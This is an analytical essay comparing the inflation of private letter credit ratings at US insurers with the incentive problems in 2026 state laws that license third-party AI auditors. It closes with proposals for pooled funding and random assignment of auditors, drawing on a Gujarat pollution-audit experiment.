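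The Royal Gazette reported in *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be impaired as publicly rated bonds with the same rating. The gap equaled two or three notches, so a private BBB performed like a public BB+ or BB. Impairments were still rare, at less than 1 percent, but the data came from fairly good years. Agencies also downgraded privately rated bonds less often. Bonds that moved from the NAIC's in-house grading to a private rating were upgraded more than four times as often as they were downgraded.

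*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, used defaults instead of impairments, counting a bond as defaulted once it fell into the NAIC's lowest category. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted at 0.43 percent a year, compared with 0.09 percent for those with public ratings. The exact ratio is uncertain because the sample had only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds of all grades.

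Drexler and Polacek also explain why a higher yield can overstate how inflated a rating is. Insurers' privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more than comparable public ones. Part of that difference compensated for default risk, but part compensated for the bonds being hard to sell, which a credit rating is not supposed to measure. After allowing for other differences, Drexler and Polacek estimate the extra default risk at about one notch overall and three notches among the better-rated half of the bonds.

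The agency KBRA, which issues many private ratings, published a reply to the Columbia study by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). They point out that an impairment is an accounting decision and that the study counts a one-dollar write-down the same as one of several million. It could not see which agency had rated each bond. Its strongest results came from junk-rated bonds, about a tenth of the privately rated total, yet its capital estimate moves every private rating down two notches. Even then, insurers would need only about $4 billion more, or half a percent of the industry's capital. (Press reports of the study put the figure at $4.5 billion.)

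The objection about junk bonds is strong, and the Chicago results strengthen it in one respect. Drexler and Polacek found almost no rating inflation among lower-rated bonds and a lot among higher-rated ones, roughly the opposite of the Columbia pattern. A uniform correction of two notches is therefore crude. But both studies find that private ratings are too high on average, and the same-company comparison also suggests this without using defaults or impairments. All three rely on insurers' filings, so an error in how insurers label their bonds could affect them all.

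The $4 billion figure is reassuring only as an average, because a shortfall would be concentrated in insurers with a large share of privately rated holdings. Private ratings cover more than 20 percent of the rated portfolio at some insurers affiliated with Apollo, Blackstone, KKR and Eldridge, according to the Royal Gazette.

### Egan-Jones and the agencies' defense

*Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about 128 ratings per analyst, or one every two working days. Some were probably annual updates, which take less work than new ratings. The founder, Sean Egan, credits investment in technology, including AI, for this output and compares his company to Tesla.

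Blue Owl, Carlyle and Apollo say in fund documents that they do not accept Egan-Jones's ratings. Egan dismisses his critics as hostile to technology and notes that Tricolor, a car lender that went bankrupt in 2025, had investment-grade ratings from competitors. But a 2024 study by Bonsall and co-authors, cited by Gschossmann and colleagues, found Egan-Jones's ratings more optimistic than other agencies'. In 2022 the SEC penalized Egan-Jones and its founder over conflicts of interest.

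In Xia's study, competition from this agency improved S&P's corporate ratings because investors were paying the agency for accuracy. Investors often pay for private letter ratings too, but an insurer that needs to save capital wants a high rating. Investor payment therefore produces accurate ratings only if the investor benefits from accuracy.

KBRA says it uses the same methods, analysts and governance for its private ratings as for its public ones, and Morningstar DBRS makes a similar claim. Even if both claims are true, private ratings could still be too high overall, because insurers can shop for the agency whose method favors a particular bond.

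KBRA also reports that its private structured-finance ratings were more stable than its public ones, at 97.7 percent compared with 96 percent by its own measure. However, stable ratings are not always accurate. The Columbia study found fewer downgrades but more impairments among privately rated bonds, so some of that stability may come from agencies being slow to react.

Officials began to voice concern in late 2025. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that ratings on private loans at US insurers may have been systematically inflated, and it was concerned about fire sales in a crisis (Harris and Healy, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*, 2025). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said alarm bells were starting to ring, and the chair of UBS accused insurers of ratings shopping (Alternative Credit Investor, *Insurers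 and private credit*, 2025). In May 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, warned that private credit had not been through a long downturn (Segram, *The Rating Reforms Needed to Tackle Private Credit's Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

Rated note feeders borrow from insurers by selling them rated notes and invest the money in private credit funds. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* that Moody's thinks these vehicles save capital but warns that their credit risk is untested. Moody's competes with the smaller agencies, so it has a commercial reason to criticize this market. However, ICLE, a law and economics research center, argues in a white paper that overly strict capital rules could keep insurers out of useful investments without making them more solvent.

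### Who can correct an unpublished rating

A public rating that is too high can embarrass the agency. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) models a market in which investors trade on a bond's credit risk after an agency has rated it. In the model, the price reveals information that makes a mistaken rating easier to spot, so the agency has more reason to be accurate.

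Private credit offers few such signals. Credit Benchmark's *The Transparency Gap in Private Markets*, which describes the Columbia results, reports that more than 96 percent of insurers' privately rated holdings had no public rating at the same time, and that the difference in impairments disappeared where a public rating existed. Credit Benchmark sells credit data, so it has an interest in this argument. KBRA objects that the group with both kinds of rating was very small. Borrowers willing to get a public rating may also be safer to begin with.

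The buyers may have known when a rating was too high. Drexler and Polacek found that a bond's yield predicted default well even when its private rating did not, so buyers had demanded extra interest for the extra risk. Before 2008, by contrast, investors in mortgage CDOs had accepted very little extra interest. But an insurer that knows a rating is too high has no reason to complain, because it collects the higher interest and holds less capital. Its policyholders bear some of the risk but can't see the rating.

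Correcting private ratings therefore depends on regulators. In 2024 the NAIC published a review of 109 securities that its staff had graded and that later received private ratings. The private ratings averaged three notches higher than the staff's grades. That average probably overstates the usual gap, because insurers that disliked the staff's grade had the most reason to buy a private rating. The NAIC withdrew the review in May 2025 after complaints from the industry, and had not published a new version by June 2026.

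The NAIC has gained stronger powers since then. Since 2022 insurers have had to submit a report explaining each private rating, and since 2024 a bond without a report has been treated as roughly CCC, with a capital requirement of 23.8 percent. Since January 2026 regulators have been able to challenge a rating by comparing the bond's yield, or another agency's grade, with those of similar bonds. An unusually high yield therefore counts as a warning, which it did not in the CDO models. The NAIC is also working on a process that could bar agencies with persistent problems.

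Outside researchers could study these ratings only because insurers must mark them in their filings. The Columbia researchers' data did not identify which agency issued each rating, so their findings damaged the reputation of every agency in the group, including any whose ratings were sound. If the public filings named the agency, researchers could compare bonds rated BBB by one agency with those rated BBB by another, without seeing the borrowers' confidential finances.

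## Laws that license AI auditors

Insurers buy private letter ratings largely because state rules let them hold less capital against a bond with a high grade. Frank Partnoy uses the term "regulatory license" for the value that such a rule adds to a rating. The bond's owner then needs the grade whether or not it is accurate, so an agency can sell grades without being good at rating bonds. Several American states passed laws about AI auditors in 2026. An audit could become a similar license if passing it gives a developer a legal benefit.

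### How a rating becomes a license

Partnoy's argument depends on three premises: rules reward the grade itself, few firms can issue a grade the rules accept, and agencies go unpunished when they get a grade wrong.

There is good evidence that regulation gives investors a reason to act on ratings. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, give the example of 1930s rules that barred banks from buying bonds rated below BBB. Investors had already been buying ratings for more than two decades, so regulation can't explain all of the demand. But insurers became less likely to sell downgraded mortgage securities once ratings no longer set their capital requirements, so at least part of the earlier selling was a reaction to the rule.

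The premise about scarcity is weaker. The SEC recognized only three rating agencies by the end of 2000, but private credit has many competing agencies, and their ratings are still too high on average.

Clark and Hadfield list what protected American rating agencies from punishment. The SEC shielded recognized agencies from lawsuits over their ratings. Courts accepted that ratings were opinions protected by free-speech law. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power over the agencies but barred it from regulating how they determined their ratings.

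A damaged reputation does not always make a rating agency stricter. Clark and Hadfield cite Baghai and Becker (2019), who found that S&P, after errors forced it to withdraw some ratings, won business back by rating more optimistically than its competitors. The usual reply, that a bad rating damages an agency's reputation, is nevertheless a serious objection, because the agencies had official recognition from 1975 and were still known for toughness in the 1990s.

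Customers normally stop paying for bad information, and the regulatory license weakened that safeguard. But the license can't explain by itself why ratings failed when they did, because something else, such as a mistaken correlation assumption or pressure from a bank, still had to make the ratings wrong.

### Five laws and bills

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent verification organization (IVO) as a licensed expert body that checks whether an AI system meets specific criteria. In the table below, the rows for Illinois, Connecticut and the federal bill use that paper's overview, and the California rows follow the enacted texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

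| Law or bill | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves the auditors? | Legal benefit of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | A court can consider the audit as evidence |
| California AB 1405 | No | Auditors must register with the same agency from 2029 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No approval body; the auditor must be competent | None listed |
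| Connecticut HB 5222 | No; a pilot program | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs | "Evidentiary support" in civil cases |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months | US Department of Commerce licenses IVOs | None listed |

From 2029, nobody may sell an audit of an AI developer's compliance with California law without registering under AB 1405. Registration is mostly paperwork, including contact details, a list of the laws the auditor covers, and a description of its methods. SB 813 creates a higher status, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors that demonstrate expertise. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria and its procedures for suspending an IVO, which can cover conflicts of interest, false statements and security lapses. The SEC never published formal criteria when it recognized rating agencies, so California is starting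 with clearer rules.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act covers developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer's auditors must check whether it has complied with the act and has adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

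The federal bill has little chance of passing in this Congress, which ends in January 2027. But the bill's audit section won praise from safety advocates and AI companies, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026).

### What a certificate is worth in court

SB 813 could have created a much more valuable license. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes a March 2025 draft that made certification an affirmative defense. A developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time, even if the developer had been careless. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct.

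The draft also put few checks on the certifiers. California's attorney general would have chosen them but could not have changed their plans, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify and named itself as one.

By May the draft offered a rebuttable presumption instead, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That autumn, Fathom still favored giving companies some protection from liability in return for voluntary certification, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. The enacted law has neither protection and treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

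The more a certificate is worth, the more reason developers have to look for a lenient certifier. In an invented example, a developer expects to lose $200 million in lawsuits, and its product has a 60 percent chance of passing a strict certifier's audit and a 95 percent chance of passing a lenient one's. If a certificate defeats every suit, the lenient certifier is worth $70 million more to the developer than the strict one. If a certificate is only evidence and cuts the expected losses by a tenth, the difference is $7 million. A court that can ask how the certifier did its work may give a lenient audit less weight, which would reduce the difference further.

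Connecticut's "evidentiary support" could be worth more or less than this, depending on how much weight judges and juries give it. The incentive is different in Illinois and under the federal bill. The legal requirement for an auditor guarantees demand for audits, but a favorable report gives developers no listed protection in court.

### Who chooses, who pays and who sees the report

California and Illinois let a developer choose and pay its auditor, but they ban fees that depend on the result, the way CDO rating fees usually did. The Illinois audit recurs every year, so an auditor that reports a serious violation still risks losing the next year's contract.

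Illinois also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 813 requires an IVO to be operationally independent of the company it assesses and free from that company's control.

AB 1405 has the most detailed rules. Auditors cannot assess systems or controls that they designed, or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for what they are auditing. This past-employment rule is stricter than the voluntary AEF-1 checklist. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law dropped that rule, so auditors can start job talks as soon as the audit ends.

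A licensed accounting firm automatically meets AB 1405's independence rules if it complies with its own profession's standards. Those standards are well established, but they were written with financial statements in mind, and a firm could follow them without understanding how a language model behaves.

The laws also differ in what auditors measure. Irwin points out that Illinois holds developers to their own promises. Each developer writes a safety framework on the topics the act lists, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. A developer could therefore make its audit easier by promising less. Illinois developers write much of the test themselves, unlike CDO arrangers, who had to build their deals to pass a test someone else had written.

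The FRONTIER AI Act would also require auditors to judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough. A Massachusetts bill that lawmakers were still negotiating in November would combine yearly compliance audits with an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months.

The public would see little of what auditors find. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the developer, and the state publishes only the auditor's registration details. Illinois gives its attorney general and its emergency management agency access to the full report, while the developer publishes a high-level summary, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). SB 813 requires IVOs to report each year on their methods and relevant changes in their funding, but not on their findings. Outsiders would therefore struggle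 to identify a lenient auditor, as they struggle to identify a lenient rating agency when it issues private letter ratings.

A more worrying provision, in a June 2026 discussion draft from the two representatives who later introduced the FRONTIER AI Act, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. A small evaluator might well need some protection, since a single suit could bankrupt it. But immunity this broad would repeat the SEC's treatment of the rating agencies and remove one of the few penalties for a careless audit. Kalkar and colleagues list the immunity as part of the draft but not of the introduced bill.

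### How AI writers have used the rating agencies

Six years before these laws, Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set safety goals and license private regulators. AI companies would be free to choose which regulator to hire. Clark and Hadfield recognized that this looked a lot like the credit rating system, and treated that system's failure as a warning.

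They drew three lessons from it. Government needs enough money and independence to supervise private regulators, which may otherwise compete by lowering their standards. It must prevent a few firms from dominating. It must also be able to revoke a bad regulator's license, which the SEC could hardly do to Moody's or S&P once so many rules depended on their ratings.

The evidence from ratings supports the lessons about supervision and removal better than the lesson about competition. As long as companies choose their own regulator, each new regulator gives them another chance to find a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield would answer that the government supervisor in their proposal measures results. That works for results that appear quickly, such as the accident rate of delivery drones. But the supervisor has nothing to measure for a catastrophe that may never happen, just as a AAA bond's good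 record before 2007 was little evidence of how it would do in a crash.

In July 2026, Scholl used the comparison more narrowly in the online publication Transformer, as an argument about ratings shopping. Kalkar and colleagues repeat it and conclude that companies should not choose their evaluators.

That conclusion is sensible, but the history behind it is incomplete. If a government had assigned rating agencies at random in 2006, every deal would still have gone to an agency with much the same mistaken view of house prices. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the AI developer makes the evaluator freer to report what it finds, but doesn't improve its methods.

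### A common fund for AI audits

In Kalkar and colleagues' plan, developers would still pay for evaluations but would lose control over who does them. Such a fund might pay organizations like their own, so they are not neutral, but the plan is unusually specific:

1. **Fee.** A law requires each company to pay in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much work its models will need. Drug companies have paid fees toward the US government's review of their products since 1992.
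2. **Fund administrator.** A separate body collects the money. Neither developers nor evaluators help govern it, and a public authority approves its budget.
3. **Assignment.** Qualified IVOs bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation. A committee whose members serve fixed terms compares the plans on quality and security first, and on price afterward. A company can object that an evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, but it cannot pick another.
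4. **Milestone payment.** The administrator pays when the evaluator finishes collecting data, delivers its evidence and submits its report. The evaluator earns the same whether it finds many failures or none.
5. **Quality review.** The body that licenses IVOs re-examines some evaluations at random, along with the most consequential ones and those that draw credible complaints. An evaluator with unsupported conclusions has to redo the work at its own expense, and repeated failures can cost it its license.

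The plan also covers access, which developers control even when they pay no fee. An arbitrator would issue binding decisions in disputes over what an evaluator may see. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding records.

Garcia and Siegel Singh, whom Kalkar and colleagues cite, likewise object that evaluators who want repeat business have a reason to give clients favorable evaluations. A September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, provide funding and assign auditors neutrally. Like the rating board that Congress left out of the Dodd-Frank Act, it would prevent sellers from choosing who evaluates their products.

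Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, had already suggested that each leading company could contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. Anthropic alone expects to spend far more than that on the Accenture arrangement, at least $200 million a year on average.

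Their fund would be voluntary at first, and an industry group would help to start it. A company unhappy with its assessor could stop contributing. For example, Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put in a trust for the board that reviews its decisions on what users may post, but the board still depends on Meta to add more. Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory fee avoids this weakness, though a legislature would have to pass it.

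### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best test of these ideas is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as an arranger chose and paid a rating agency.

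The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, who was paid from a central pool at a fixed fee meant to cover the cost of proper measurements. Engineers later repeated the auditors' readings at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as if they had chosen numbers that would pass. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

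This is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can corrupt audits, and that a regulator can fix the problem. The experiment is fairly similar to the pooled-fund plan, since both use central payment, outside assignment and checks on completed work. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A fund that copied the central payment but skipped the checks might achieve much less.

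The main limit is that pollution can be measured again. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the two readings. Some AI findings can also be rechecked. If an auditor reports that a model failed a set of hacking tasks, a second team can run the same model on the same tasks. But nobody can rerun a test to check a judgment that a developer's plan for preventing a catastrophe is adequate. A reviewer can check the reasoning behind it, but two careful, honest experts may disagree.

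Kalkar and colleagues accept that many AI evaluation methods have not yet been shown to measure what they are supposed to measure. They would require only the methods that work and add others later. The quality reviews could then resemble Gujarat's for the measurable part of an audit, while the rest would depend more on professional judgment.

Another difficulty is the small number of leading AI developers. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so a dishonest auditor with many clients was likely to get caught eventually. If an AI auditor files one misleading report a year and reviewers re-examine a random fifth of all reports, the auditor has a 33 percent chance of going undetected for five years. With so few developers, however, reviewers could repeat part of every audit.

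The experiment also dealt with auditors who misreported what they could have measured correctly, and it did not test what happens when honest auditors share a faulty instrument. Random assignment won't help AI evaluators find a problem that all their methods miss.

### Too few auditors

Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors to choose from. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about corporate governance. In a letter opposing AB 1405, business groups called the existing AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". Their opposition gave them a motive to say so, but Irwin found that advocates of auditing also worried about a shortage of auditors.

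The total work may not be enormous. If six developers were subject to the Illinois law, the Massachusetts bill and the FRONTIER AI Act, they would need about 42 audits and assessments a year. METR's study of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks. If each audit took the same effort, about 25 full-time specialists could do them all. That estimate is probably too low, because METR studied one question and a full audit covers many. But even four times as many specialists, about 100, would be a small profession.

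Finding independent specialists is harder, since so many have ties to the leading developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers may form a "monoculture" with similar ideas about which risks matter. AB 1405's bar on recent employees will further shrink the pool of specialists for each audit.

A shortage of auditors also makes them hard to discipline. If a state has only three competent auditors and a law requires annual audits, suspending one could leave a developer unable to comply. The SEC had a similar problem with the big rating agencies.

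Lawmakers have a few ways to reduce the pressure. Illinois delayed its audits until 2028, giving the field about a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Representative Sara Jacobs told Transformer that she and Don Beyer were writing a federal bill under which the government would do some of the work until there were enough IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of their fund on training and new evaluators. AB 1405 makes it easy for accounting firms to enter the field, and they could supply staff sooner, but they would need to hire technical experts from the same small group.

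### A captured administrator

A common fund moves the power to choose auditors from several developers to one administrator. If developers gained influence over that administrator, all audits could become lenient at the same time, and no developer would need to shop for a lenient auditor.

Clark and Hadfield describe how official supervision failed at Boeing before the 2018 and 2019 crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing manage many of the employees who certified its planes. Government investigators found that the agency's managers had overruled staff who wanted to hold Boeing to account. In another case, an inspector responsible for nearly 400 people doing certification work for the agency reviewed the work of only nine in a year. The agency became ineffective without any bribery, because it had too few inspectors and was too close to a company it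 depended on.

An AI regulator could end up in the same position. The federal testing center that would license IVOs under the June discussion draft has a small budget. California must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the subject better than most state officials and have a stake in the rules. Political pressure could also work against AI companies, if an administration used the choice of auditor to punish one it disliked.

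Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent capture by dividing the work. One body would license evaluators and review their quality, another would hold the money and assign evaluators, and neither would conduct evaluations. Committee members would serve fixed terms and step aside when they had a conflict of interest, and an outside auditor would examine the fund's accounts each year. These rules would help, but the fund administrator would still be part of the licensing body, and people from the same small field might staff both.

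Their committee would also have considerable discretion in comparing bids, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had favored an evaluator that developers liked. Gujarat's method made such favoritism harder. The licensing body could publish a list of auditors qualified for each type of work, remove those with a conflict of interest, and draw one at random in public. A random draw might miss the best expert for a particular model, which matters when there are so few. But anyone could check the draw, and a developer would gain nothing by befriending the person who ran it.
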